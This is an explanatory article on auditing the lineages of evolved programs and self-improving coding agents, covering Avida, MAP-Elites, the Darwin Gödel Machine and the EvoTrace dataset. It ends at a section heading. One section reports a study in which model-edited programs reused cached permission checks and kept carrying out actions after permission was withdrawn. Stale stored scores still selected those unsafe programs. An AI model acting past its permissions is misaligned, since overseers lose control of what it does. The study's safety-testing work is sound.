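An auditor can read through 344 steps, but some runs leave thousands of lineages that are much longer. In *Interpreting the Tape of Life*, Dolson and colleagues define measures that summarise them. Three apply to a single lineage, such as the invented one with NOT:

- **Lineage length** is the number of states along the lineage, and the auditor chooses what counts as a state. The invented lineage has eight organisms, five genotypes and four successive phenotypes (no function, NOT, no function, NOT). A phenotype is the set of an organism's observable traits.
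- **Mutation accumulation** counts the mutations, either in total or by their effect at the time. Here there are four, of which two were beneficial, one neutral and one harmful.
- **Phenotypic volatility** measures how often the phenotype changes, which here is three times. The lineage has only two distinct phenotypes, so the three changes mean that it went back and forth between them.

Other measures apply to the tree of everything still alive, after the software has pruned the extinct branches. Suppose the organism in generation 7 is X, and two others, Y and Z, are alive at the same time:

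```
0 ─ 1 ─ 2 ─ 3 ─ 4 ─ 5 ─┬─ 6 ─┬─ X
                       │     └─ Y
                       └─ 6' ── Z
```

The most recent common ancestor of all three is the organism in generation 5, so its depth is five steps. Phylogenetic diversity is the number of organisms in the smallest tree that connects this ancestor to every living organism. Here it is six: the ancestor, 6, 6', X, Y and Z. Mean pairwise distance is the average number of links between two living organisms. X and Y are two links apart, and Z is four links from each of them, so the mean is 3.33.

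Dolson and colleagues tested how such measures respond to selection and mutation. They evolved populations of 1,000 agents for 5,000 generations on four simple landscapes, where a genome is a pair of coordinates and fitness is the height at that point. They controlled the strength of selection through tournament size, the number of randomly drawn agents that compete for each chance to reproduce. Larger tournaments mean stronger selection.

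Higher mutation rates pushed the common ancestor further back in time, raised phylogenetic diversity and added harmful steps to the lineage of the fittest organism. Stronger selection made the common ancestor more recent and lowered diversity. In the main comparison, it had no clear effect on the number of harmful steps, which stayed near 2,500, or about half of all generations, at every tournament size. Stronger selection clearly reduced them only at the lowest mutation rate. Most of these lineages stayed near a single fitness peak while mutations repeatedly moved them slightly off it. A long list of harmful steps is therefore weak evidence that any of them helped produce a later trait. In the EQU lineage, the evidence that the mutation at step 110 helped came from undoing it.

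These patterns changed when the team reserved places for organisms in different regions of the landscape so that several groups could coexist. The common ancestor was then much older, and the effect of mutation rate on several measures reversed. An auditor therefore has to know whether the search protects diversity before inferring the strength of selection from the age of the common ancestor.

The team also ran Avida in four environments, with 30 populations of 500 organisms in each. Phylogenetic diversity persisted only where each logic function drew on its own limited resource. In an environment that alternated between rewarding NOT while punishing NAND and doing the reverse, phenotypes changed most often, but the lineages had few distinct ones, much as in the invented example. The limited-resource environment produced fewer changes but many more distinct phenotypes per change. An auditor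 who counted only changes would miss the difference between a lineage that alternates between two behaviours and one that keeps finding new ones.

### Inferring conditions from the shape of a tree

Sometimes an auditor has a tree but doesn't know the conditions that produced it. *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure* (Moreno, Rodriguez-Papa and Dolson, 2024) tested how much a tree's shape alone reveals about those conditions. Spatial structure means that agents compete only with nearby agents, and ecology means that groups in different niches can coexist.

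Their simplest model had 32,768 agents and ran for 262,144 generations. Each agent had a single number that was both its genome and its fitness. They compared a plain version with versions that had weaker selection, stronger selection, 1,024 separate islands, or one of three strengths of ecology, and ran each version 50 times. They also ran experiments in Avida and in Gen3sis, a simulation of how species spread and split across a continent.

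The conditions clearly affected the shape of the trees, but several had similar effects. In the simplest model, every change from the plain version made the tree more balanced, with branches that divided more evenly. Both weaker and stronger selection did this, so balance can't be used to tell them apart. The total distance between all pairs of living agents fell under strong selection and rose under every other change.

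Weak selection and spatial structure are the hardest pair to separate because all four of the study's measures moved in the same direction under both. The two conditions had the largest effects on total distance, both raising it, and they also made the average living agent more isolated on the tree. A tree with many old branches may therefore come from a search that barely favours better agents, or from one in which good agents rarely meet their rivals.

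The mean distance between pairs fell under weak selection and spatial structure, but the total distance rose. Every tree had the same number of living agents, so the total should equal the mean multiplied by a constant. The two calculations must therefore differ in a way their stated definitions don't show, and an auditor should check how the software computes them before using either.

In the simplest model, only strong selection lowered the total distance. In Avida, strong selection had no significant effect on any of the four measures. The change to selection was more indirect there, since it altered how often reproduction killed the parent and which organisms a newborn could replace. Ecology had weaker effects than spatial structure. When Avida's organisms also competed only with their neighbours, a rich ecology with 28 rewarded tasks was still detectable, but the two weaker ecologies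 were not.

The effects also depend on whether the tree tracks individuals, genotypes or species. In Avida, several effects, especially those of spatial structure, changed direction when the tree tracked genotypes instead of individuals. In Gen3sis, which tracks species, most effects were the opposite of those in the trees of individuals, though Gen3sis also let the number of species grow while the other models kept their populations fixed. An auditor therefore can't expect a log of genotypes to show the pattern found in a study of individuals.

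Reconstructed trees are usually good enough for this kind of analysis. With 435 inherited marks per genome, most measures were statistically indistinguishable from those of the true tree, and two of the four showed no detectable bias with only 68 marks, though the results were less consistent in Avida. The lack of a baseline is a larger obstacle, because the comparisons depend on repeated runs under plain conditions, which an auditor who receives one finished run may be unable to produce. Moreno and colleagues conclude that the direction of the effects gives no straightforward way to tell the three influences apart.

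If the same mutation arose many times, auditors can ask whether it helps its bearers at first but harms their descendants' long-term prospects. A mutation that makes a virus multiply faster inside one patient, for example, may also make it spread to fewer new patients. Moreno, Hasanzadeh Fard and colleagues (2025), in *Extending a Phylogeny-based Method for Detecting Signatures of Multi-level Selection*, looked for such mutations by picking out those that appear more often than chance predicts but start smaller or shorter-lived branches than other mutations do. In simulated epidemics where the true effects were known, the method detected mutations that changed fitness by 30% but missed those that changed it by 10%.

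This method needs records of extinct branches, which many logs prune. It also needs many independent origins of the mutation, because the statistical test becomes unreliable below about 30 observations. A run of 20 coding agents is far too small, so the auditor has to rely on the lineage and on experiments with its members.

### The mutation that completes a trait

Lenski and colleagues call the mutation that separates the first organism to perform EQU from its parent "pivotal", but only to mark a milestone. The pivotal change was a single mutation in 19 of the 23 populations and a double mutation in the other four. Some mutations replaced an instruction, and others were insertions, deletions or, in one case, a small duplication. The replacements alone used 10 of the 26 possible instructions. Each change produced EQU only because of the genome in which it occurred. Lineages took between 51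 and 721 steps to reach that point.

Knockouts can't identify the pivotal mutation as the cause either. In the organism from step 111, removing the pivotal instruction eliminates EQU, but so does removing any one of 34 others. The pivotal instruction stands out in the history because it came last. An auditor should therefore find the step at which each necessary part entered the lineage and work out what it did for the organisms that carried it then.

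The benefit of the pivotal mutation also depended on the evaluator. Twenty of the 23 pivotal mutations removed at least one function that the parent had, and 13 made copying less efficient. Without a reward for EQU, 20 of the 23 would have been harmful.

The same problem arises in the invented run of six coding agents, where F's rule for narrower searches depends on the output cutter it inherited from D. Testing the agents for these searches would show that F was the first to make them, and comparing F with D would reveal the new rule. The comparison would miss the cutter, which is just as necessary, because it is the same in both agents.

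## Reading an archive of earlier agents

With an archive, an auditor can run the champion's rivals as well as its ancestors, and check whether another agent from the same period had the same trait and did worse. But the search's rules shaped the tree, because they determined which agents entered the archive, which stayed and which became parents.

### Archives that grow and archives that overwrite

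Some archives never delete an agent. Others overwrite old agents, and the best-known example is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a few features in which agents can differ, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the possible values into a grid of cells. Each cell holds at most one agent, called its elite, which is the highest scorer found so far with those features. The search picks an elite, mutates it, scores the child and finds the child's cell. If the cell is empty or the child scores higher than the current elite, the child takes the place and the software deletes any old elite.

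Suppose the invented run of six agents had used MAP-Elites with only two cells, one for small harnesses and one for large:

```
agent   score   cell    result
A       20      small   fills an empty cell
B       17      large   fills an empty cell
C       29      small   replaces A
D       26      large   replaces B
F       34      large   replaces D
```

B enters the archive despite its low score because its cell was empty, and it stays long enough to produce D. E would never have existed, because D displaced E's parent first. At the end, the archive contains only C and F, and all their ancestors are gone. An auditor could compare the best small agent with the best large one, but couldn't find out where F's output cutter came from unless the run had saved the displaced agents elsewhere.

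An archive that never deletes agents would still have A, B and D. But it takes more storage, and nothing guarantees variety, so it may fill up with near-copies of one successful agent. It also usually has an admission rule, so the failures are missing.

Survival in MAP-Elites is weak evidence of quality. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume* explains that agents in this family of algorithms compete only within their own niche, or cell, so a poor agent can remain because no other agent landed there. A poor agent doesn't show that its cell is a bad one, either. Mouret and Clune found that one run often missed a good solution for a cell when another run found one. They attribute the differences between maps to chance and each run's history. An auditor should therefore compare several runs before concluding that a type of agent can't do well.

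### Looking for stepping stones

MAP-Elites is supposed to work well because its cells preserve varied stepping stones. *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020) tested this by comparing the ancestors of robots evolved with MAP-Elites and two other algorithms. The MAP-Elites ancestors covered more of the search space. A linear model could predict a run's maximum fitness from the ancestors' coverage and QD-score, which combines the number of cells filled with how well their occupants perform. Part of this predictive power is to be expected, since the QD-score includes the ancestors' own performance and good agents tend to have good parents.

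Nadizar, Rusin and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Stepping Stones in MAP-Elites*, used search trajectory networks. In such a network, each node is a place that the search visited, and links join the places it visited in succession. What counts as a place is up to the analyst. In an example on conference slides from INSTICC (2024), it is a robot's position in a maze at the end of a trial. To identify stepping stones, Nadizar and colleagues drew on betweenness centrality, a standard measure of how many routes through a network pass through a given node $v$:

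$$b(v) = \sum_{s \neq v \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}.$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths from $s$ to $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that go through $v$. In the original six-agent tree, B lies on the paths from A to D, E and F, so its value is 3. D has a value of 2 and C has 0. B is the most central agent even though it had the lowest score of any agent that started, as one would expect of a stepping stone.

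Nadizar and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary genetic algorithm on a robot navigation task. The controllers were polynomials, neural networks or symbolic formulae stored as trees. They found clearer evidence of stepping stones in MAP-Elites, particularly with the representations they call more "direct" and "local".

Betweenness describes only a node's position. One of the three paths through B leads to E, which never started. A node that many paths cross may have supplied something later agents needed, or the search may have gone that way by chance. The measure is useful mainly for deciding which archived agents to test first.

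### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) of Zhang, Hu and colleagues keeps a growing archive of coding agents that edit their own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. DGM tests changes on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof. The seed agent was a language model with a shell and a simple editor that could only show or overwrite whole files. In each iteration, the software samples a parent from the archive, and another model reads a log of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement. The parent then implements the improvement in its own code to produce a child.

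The child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase. Its score doesn't affect admission, so a child that does worse than its parent still gets in. The score does affect which agents become parents. The software draws agent $i$ with a probability proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the fraction of tasks it solved and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. Any agent with a less than perfect score can become a parent, but the weights differ greatly:

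| Score | No working children | 4 working children | 9 working children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.047 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 40% | 0.269 | 0.054 | 0.027 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.050 |

A childless agent that solves half the tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, it is only slightly more likely to be chosen than the weaker one, if the weaker one still has none.

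Broken children don't count towards $n_i$, so an agent that has produced ten of them is as likely to be the next parent as one that has produced none, and the two look identical in the archive. Only 51.3% of the agents generated in the main run could still edit code. At one new agent per iteration for 80 iterations, about 39 agents are missing from the tree.

The main run used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real software projects. Testing was expensive (about $350 for 60 tasks), so Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested each new agent in stages. It first tried 10 tasks, to check that it could edit code at all. If it could, it tried 50 more. Agents that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive went on to 200 tasks.

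Scores in this tree are therefore based on different numbers of tasks, and the mix of tasks also changes. Twenty-five of the first 60 tasks come from one project, Sphinx, but none of the next 140 do, so its share drops from 42% of the first 60 to 12.5% of all 200. An agent that does worse on Sphinx than on the other projects will score higher on the larger set without any change to its code.

Over 80 iterations, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. A version without an archive, which always modified the latest working agent, reached 23.0%, and one that always modified the best scorer reached 39.7%. These results support the idea that the search benefited from weaker ancestors. However, Zhang, Hu and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system, with three runs on another benchmark, so chance could explain some of the difference.

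These are 2025 results with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Epoch AI has since rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. Some agents in the archive may therefore have lost points for correct work.

### What the DGM tree leaves open

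Node 24 in the published tree has a great many descendants. It may be a key innovation on which many others built, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe it, but the parent-choice rule would also give many children to an agent that was merely the first to score well. If the archive held ten childless agents that score 20%, a new agent that scores 40% would be chosen as the parent about 36% of the time. Its children inherit most of its code and probably much of its score, so they would also be more likely to be chosen. Node 24 could therefore have many descendants even if it were no easier to improve than the other agents.

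The champion's lineage also includes two agents, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored below their parents. The search continued from them and eventually produced an agent better than all its predecessors. Zhang, Hu and colleagues see this as a benefit of keeping weaker agents, though a search that always bred from the best scorer might have found another path just as good.

A dip may also be measurement noise. With 60 tasks, each task is worth 1.7 points, and the same agent can solve a different set of tasks when it runs again. The archive lets an auditor check for this by running the parent and child repeatedly on the same tasks, as long as the original model is still available. If the child really is worse, its descendants may have succeeded because of the harmful change or in spite of it. Lenski and colleagues settled that question for the harmful mutation before EQU by undoing it in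 the descendant, and an auditor could undo a code edit in the same way.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues' claim of a "traceable lineage" holds for the agents that entered the archive. An auditor can follow the code changes from the seed to the champion, and since the agents can't modify the procedure that maintains the archive, they have no ordinary way to alter the record of their ancestry. But the lineage doesn't show how many similar changes produced broken agents. The team promised to release full logs, which could fill this gap if they cover the discarded agents. Even with complete logs, an auditor can't tell from a list of changes and scores which change caused a gain, or whether an agent became a parent on merit or by luck.

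### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that an agent's own score is a poor guide to what will come of it. A high scorer may have descendants that never improve, while a mediocre agent may start a line that improves for a long time. They call this the metaproductivity-performance mismatch and propose to judge an agent by its clade, which is the agent together with all its descendants. If the search chooses its final agent by true performance, the clade metaproductivity of agent $a$ in tree $T$ is

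$$\mathrm{CMP}_\pi(T, a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a' \in C(T_B, a)} U(a')\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the search procedure, $T_B$ is the tree when the budget runs out, $C(T_B, a)$ is the clade of $a$ in that tree, and $U$ is the fraction of tasks an agent solves. In words, it is the expected performance of the best agent in the clade by the end of the run. It differs from fitness, because an agent can leave a hundred descendants that are all poor.

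Nobody can observe this expectation during a run, so the search estimates it by pooling the test results of the whole clade:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{n^C_{\text{success}}(a)}{n^C_{\text{success}}(a) + n^C_{\text{failure}}(a)}.$$

Here $n^C_{\text{success}}(a)$ and $n^C_{\text{failure}}(a)$ count the tests that the clade's members have passed and failed.

Suppose each agent in the original six-agent run took 100 tests, except E, which never started. B's clade passed 17 + 26 + 34 = 77 of 300 tests, or 25.7%. C has no descendants and passed 29% of its tests. The estimate therefore favours C, even though B's clade contains the champion. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reduces this problem by testing promising agents more often. If F had taken 400 tests and passed 34% of them, B's clade would have passed 179 of 600, or 29.8%, and moved ahead of C.

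To choose a parent, the search randomly draws a plausible success rate for each clade and expands the agent whose clade has the highest draw. Clades with few tests have a wider range of plausible rates, so they sometimes get the highest draw. The search assigns tests one at a time and also favours agents that have done well, so an agent that fails its first few tests may get very few more. An auditor will therefore find much less evidence about some agents in this archive than about others.

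The pooled clade estimate had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with later productivity on two benchmarks. The score-based measures in DGM and SICA, another self-improving coding agent, had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. An auditor repeating this comparison should make sure that the clade estimate doesn't already include the descendants it is supposed to predict.

DGM's parent-choice rule would still affect the result if node 24 were judged by its clade. The best of forty descendants will usually beat the best of four, even if the two groups are equally good on average. A fairer test would give several agents from the archive the same number of attempts to produce a child, and count the broken children too.

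### When stored scores go out of date

A stored score describes how an agent did on the tests it was given at the time. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when the rules change but the stored scores don't. The evolving programs carried out actions that require permission, and each run began with a correct seed program that checked for permission before every action. Language models then edited the program to lower its running cost, with instructions to obey all the permission rules. A separate record of the programs' actions revealed any that were unauthorised. To count as fully correct, a program also had to complete the requests that were permitted.

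In these tasks, a full permission check used 12 units, while looking up whether a permission token's version number had changed used only 1. An editor could therefore save many units by storing the result of one check and reusing it until the number changed, which was safe under the original rules. After eight edits, the team introduced a new rule. In half of the runs, permission now also depended on a grant from higher up, and in the other half it also depended on the resource's classification. Withdrawing the grant or changing the classification did not have to change the token's version number, so programs that relied on that number could continue to act after they had lost permission.

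The experiment had 48 histories. Half used OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving code, and half used DGM's original functions for drawing parents, updating the archive and calculating scores, but not the rest of DGM. When the team selected programs by stored score, the selected program was unsafe in 22 histories and remained so through 100 edits. Each of those 22 archives also contained a correct program.

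In one DGM history, a program from iteration 3 reused stored permission checks and scored 0.10765. Its score would have been zero under the new rules, but nobody had recalculated it. At iteration 100, selection by stored score still returned this program, even though the archive contained correct programs from iterations 9 and 13.

The remedy was to refresh the scores. In a parallel continuation of each history, the team ran the current tests on every program in the archive after 20 edits, updated the scores and the feedback given to the editor, and resumed the search. In the DGM history above, this immediately selected the program from iteration 13, before the editor had written any new code. The team also applied the current tests to the archives of the unrefreshed runs, which changed only the selected program and not the search. The table counts histories out of 48:

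| How the program was selected | Edits | Unsafe, main tests | Fully correct, main tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored scores | 60 | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Refreshed scores | 60 | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |
| Stored scores | 100 | 22 | 10 | 24 | 9 |
| Current tests, same archives | 100 | 0 | 48 | 6 | 42 |

The independent tests combined events in new ways, with longer chains of permission and overlapping requests. They exposed errors that the main tests didn't cover, which refreshing the scores can't fix. One program stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. Checking request A updated that number, which made the program's outdated decision about request B look current.

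It also matters which agents get the new tests. In a separate experiment with 72 histories, retesting only the parents chosen for editing left 22 histories with an unsafe program in use at the end. Retesting programs before they went into use left no histories with a program that was unsafe on the main tests, even when the parents were unsafe. An archive should therefore record separately which agent the search edited and which one was running.

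Returning an agent to the last version that passed its tests can be unsafe. In those 72 histories, the most recent program to have passed all the old tests was unsafe in 20 cases and made other errors in 15. Validated rollback uses an earlier program only if it passes the current tests, and pauses the agent if none does. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried it in 288 runs where the rules stayed the same. All 288 ended with a fully correct program, and the average saving over the seed was 43.5%. Ordinary editing for efficiency saved 60.9%, but only 193 of its 288 final programs were fully correct. These savings exclude the resources used for testing, which exceeded the savings when each version handled only one batch of work.

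A long period in use also does not show that an agent was good. Some systems keep the current program running if it and all the proposed replacements fail. In a follow-up with 198 histories, this rule kept unsafe programs in use for a total of 346 generations after full testing had begun, although they failed the tests every time. All but one of those generations came from histories in which Qwen3 Coder wrote the edits. An auditor who saw only which program was running could wrongly conclude that it had passed the tests.

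Old agents can also be a better starting point for repairs than the failed code. The team took 42 programs that had become unsafe and tried to fix them over six generations. Editing the failed code left 14 unsafe, while editing the original seed left one. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5, repaired nearly all of them from either starting point.

The figure of 22 in 48 is not a general failure rate for archives, because the team built the tasks and all 22 failures occurred where GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the edits. On a further task built around Casbin, an existing policy engine, the failures came from Sonnet's edits instead. The remedies also depend on tests that correctly reflect the new rules.

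Refreshing scores can make an audit harder if the new scores replace the old ones. The program from iteration 3 would then appear with a score of zero, and an auditor couldn't see why the search had favoured it. The archive should keep the original score and add the new one beside it, each with the version of the tests that produced it.

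## Reading mutation histories written by a language model

In Avida, a mutation is a copying error that changes an instruction or two, regardless of whether the change helps the program. A language model works from the parent's source code, and usually its scores and error messages, and may rewrite several functions in one edit. An auditor of a coding agent can often read the model's stated reason for a mutation as well, which no digital organism's log contains.

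The reasons a language model gives for an edit explain why it proposed the edit. The model writes them before the evaluator has run the child agent, and the rule that admits agents and chooses parents usually depends only on results. An edit meant to tidy the code can therefore survive because it happened to fix a crash. The auditor has to find out separately why the model proposed an edit and why the search kept it.

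### When purpose and effect differ

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from ahc026, a programming contest problem. At iteration 68 of one run, the model moved the definition of a data type earlier in a C++ program. It wrote in a code comment that the definition should come before any function that uses the type. Pelleriti and colleagues classify the edit as a refactor, a change that preserves behaviour, yet the score rose by 9,248.

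A change that preserves behaviour shouldn't raise a score. But C++ compilers generally reject code that uses a type before its definition, so the parent probably failed to compile and the move allowed the program to run. If so, the search kept the child because of the rest of its code, most of which it had inherited. The published example gives only the difference in score, so an auditor would need the parent's error log to confirm this.

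In a different run on the same problem, an edit that added a new search operator and changed several constants raised the score by 9,252. Two such different edits are unlikely to have raised the score by almost exactly the same amount on their own merits. A simpler explanation is that both parents had failed and scored about zero, and that a working program for this problem scores around 9,250. The new operator may have contributed very little.

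On another contest problem, the model replaced a full sort with a faster partial one, and the score rose by about $9.2 \times 10^{18}$. That is roughly the largest number a signed 64-bit integer can hold, so the increase seems to come from a placeholder score for a failed run. The same edit also reduced the number of attempts in a later phase from 500 to 200. If the parent had run out of time, either change could have fixed that. An auditor who ranked edits by score gain would put this one near the top, even though the size of the gain probably reflects the placeholder.

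Comments beside constants are even less reliable. One task was to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The parent program restarted its search 35 times, with the comment "increased restarts to escape local minima". The child reduced this to 25, with the comment "balanced restarts and run length". The model gave a plausible reason for more restarts and then another for fewer. The same edit deleted the final phase of the search, so we can't tell from the log which change produced the gain of 0.067.

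A model's reason for an edit is more useful if the model also has to predict the edit's effect. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), the editing agent pairs every change with a prediction of its effect, and the next round of tests checks that prediction. A failed prediction is good evidence that the model misunderstood the problem, but a successful one is weaker evidence that the model understood it. This is especially true if the round included several edits, because another edit could have caused the predicted effect.

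Descriptions can also mislead an auditor about which part of a finished harness caused a success. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) compares two runs of the same model on one software repair task. With the seed harness, the agent submitted a summary of its changes instead of the changes themselves, so the evaluator received no code. The evolved harness held back the empty submission and returned control to the model, which then submitted a valid patch. The evolved harness also issued a keyword-triggered reminder during this run, but this was a false alarm caused by unrelated text in the task. An auditor who knew only that the reminder came before a successful submission might have wrongly credited the reminder.

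### What 121 runs contain

Pelleriti and colleagues assembled EvoTrace, a dataset for studying such histories in bulk. It covers 121 runs with four frameworks. Three of them, OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve, appeared in earlier sections. The fourth, EvoX, changes its own search strategy during a run. Six of the 16 tasks are mathematical problems in Python, such as packing circles, and ten are contest problems in C++. Five language models wrote the edits, and each run lasted 100 iterations.

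The dataset has 10,672 programs and 10,479 edits, with the full source code, prompts, scores, error logs and parent links. Only GEPA's runs include rejected programs (1,708). ShinkaEvolve also rejects proposals that are too similar to existing programs, but its runs list no rejections, so a count of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the search accepted every proposal.

The team read samples of the edits and grouped the recurring patterns into nine types. A language model then labelled every edit by type.

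| Type | What the edit does |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Changes numbers or settings only |
| Local refinement | Adjusts a routine without changing its role |
| Architectural change | Replaces a core block with a different approach |
| Composition | Adds a component beside the existing ones |
| Efficiency | Gets the same output at lower cost |
| Bug fix | Corrects a defect |
| Pruning | Removes a phase or feature |
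| Refactor | Reorganises code without changing behaviour |
| External dependency | Adds or removes an outside library |

The first author labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.77 across the nine types, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two sets of labels matched exactly for 74.5% of the edits, though agreement was poor for the external dependency type. Overall agreement was decent, but the edits came from only three of the 121 runs, and the one person who labelled them had also proposed the first version of the categories.

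About two thirds of the edits have more than one label, which gives useless changes many opportunities to hitchhike with effective ones.

The lineages are short, with a median of 4 steps from the seed to the best program on the contest problems and 6 on the mathematical ones. Most of the budget therefore went to branches that contributed no code to the best program. An auditor can realistically read every edit in such a lineage, whereas the EQU lineage in Avida had 111 steps before the trait appeared.

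Hyperparameter tuning was the most frequent type of edit, but not the most likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues compared the odds of a gain for edits with and without each label. The odds ratio was 3.58 for external dependency (about 1% of edits), 1.61 for efficiency (about 4%) and 1.55 for architectural change (about 10%). The figure for external dependency is the least reliable, because that is the label that failed the human check. All three ratios count any rise in score as a gain, including rises from repairing a broken parent.

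Tuning was nevertheless 1.27 times as common in the winners' lineages as among all edits. An auditor should therefore expect many tuning edits in a winner's history, but their frequency doesn't show that they produced its main gains.

### Code that returns after deletion

In a typical run, about 30% of the lines added by an edit had already appeared in the lineage and been deleted. The abstract describes these lines as identical, but according to an appendix, the figure also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments or spacing, so exact copies make up at most about 30%.

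In one example, an edit deleted the setting `cooling_rate = 0.99992`. The line came back four iterations later, disappeared again after another four, and returned five iterations after that. The median gap between deletion and return was five iterations. The share of returning lines increased over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

When a line is removed and later returns, version-control tools usually attribute it to the most recent edit that added it. The original reason may be several edits further back, and the model may give a new reason each time it adds the line. To date a trait, an auditor should search the whole lineage for the line's first appearance, and should also check the score during the periods when the line was absent. If the score didn't fall when the line was removed, the line probably contributed little at that point.

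The edit format also affects the pattern. On one contest problem, when DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote patches, 20% of the code lines it changed were earlier lines with new numbers, compared with 2% when it rewrote the whole program. Histories from two runs may therefore look different simply because the models had to write their edits in different formats.

### Repeating the prompt

To find out which gains were repeatable, the team built EvoReplay, software that restores the conditions of a single step and changes one thing. This is a much smaller experiment than evolving a whole population again. The team took 36 programs, described as having set a new best score in their run, and sent each program's original prompt to a model ten more times.

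Nearly all the new programs ran, but almost none matched the original. Their median score was 0.76 of the original's. An auditor can conclude that the prompt and its context made a reasonably good program likely, and that the exact code was one of many possible results. A detail that appears only in the original program may be due to chance.

But 0.76 is a share of the total score, not of the improvement. If a parent scored 70 and its record-setting child scored 100, a repeat that scored 76 would recover 76% of the child's score but only 20% of its gain. In one such case in the published summary, the repeats reached 0.96 of the original score, and the team describes the pattern as a return to the parent. In another case, half of the repeats failed in the evaluator. Two of the four cases shown in detail have "neutral" or "regress" in their names, which suggests not all 36 programs were improvements.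 An auditor who repeats this test should report the parent's score alongside those of the child and the repeats.

### How much of a gain is tuning

A program has a structure and some constants, such as a step size or a number of restarts. If $s_0$ is the structure and $\theta$ the constants, the best score available without touching the structure is

$$f^\star_{\text{BO}}(s_0) = \max_\theta f(s_0(\theta)).$$

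Pelleriti and colleagues subtract this from the best score of the evolutionary run:

$$\Delta(s_0) = f^\star_{\text{evo}} - f^\star_{\text{BO}}(s_0).$$

A large gap would suggest that the later structural edits were needed. The estimate used programs from the middle of runs. A language model chose up to eight constants and a range for each, and Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide which values to try next, then tested 24 combinations.

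Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs, left 8 unchanged and made 6 worse. The team also compared 15 of the tuned programs with the final best score of the run, and 13 matched or beat it. On the triangle problem, one run reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning a program from the middle of that run reached 0.886.

An auditor should tune the constants in both parent and child before crediting a structural edit with a gain. Suppose a parent scores 60, and a child with a new algorithm scores 70. After the auditor tunes both with the same budget, the parent scores 69 and the child 72. The new algorithm then accounts for about 3 of the 10 points. Tuning only the parent could understate the new algorithm's benefit, because the child's constants may also be poor.

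In the run itself, the search had scores of 60 and 70 to choose from, and it may well have kept the child because of that difference. Tuning shows only that the search could have gained most of those points without the new algorithm. The 13 cases also don't show that structure is unimportant, because the programs from the middle of the runs already contained structural changes.

The samples are also small, and the tuning tests cover only the mathematical tasks. Twenty-four trials are few for tuning up to eight constants. Six programs were worse after tuning, so the search failed to find even the values already in the code. The true maximum from tuning may therefore be higher than the estimate, in which case even less of the improvement would be due to later structural edits.

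On the contest problems, the search evaluated programs by a public score, and the team later rescored the best ones on the contest organisers' private tests. By their counts, the private result improved in 9 of 30 comparisons, got worse in 9 and didn't change in 12. An edit kept for its public score may therefore not have improved the program's performance on the intended task.

### Drawing the history of the code

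Even a run of 100 programs is hard to read as a list of edits. van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, draw it as a network in which each program is a point,

$$v_i = (f_i, \mathbf{x}_i, m_i),$$

where $f_i$ is its score, $\mathbf{x}_i$ is a list of measurements of its code and $m_i$ holds its name, parents and position in the run. An arrow connects each parent to its child. The measurements come mostly from the program's syntax tree, which represents how its statements fit inside each other, and include its size, depth and number of possible paths. The horizontal axis of the plot is time, and the vertical axis is one measurement or a weighted combination of several. Programs that served as parents more often have larger points.

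They applied this to systems that evolve algorithms for three problems: minimising an unknown function, packing items into bins and finding a short route through a set of cities. In the simplest system, each parent produces one child at a time until a child improves on it, and the graph shows how many attempts that took.

Programs tended to grow longer during a run, especially with GPT-4o. More complex programs tended to score higher on the first two problems and lower on the route problem. These are correlations, and length and score will be correlated if both rise during a run, even if the extra code does nothing.

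Van Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements also miss differences in tuning. Badly tuned and well tuned versions of an algorithm have the same syntax features, so the graph can't show the changes that mattered most in the tuning tests above. It is most useful for tracking structural edits, with the constants recorded separately.

A later system, *LLaMEA-SAGE* (2026), colours the arrows by the type of prompt that produced the edit, including whether it contained an instruction to increase or decrease a particular code measurement. This helps to distinguish trends that selection favoured from those requested in the prompts.

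### Grouping programs by stated reason

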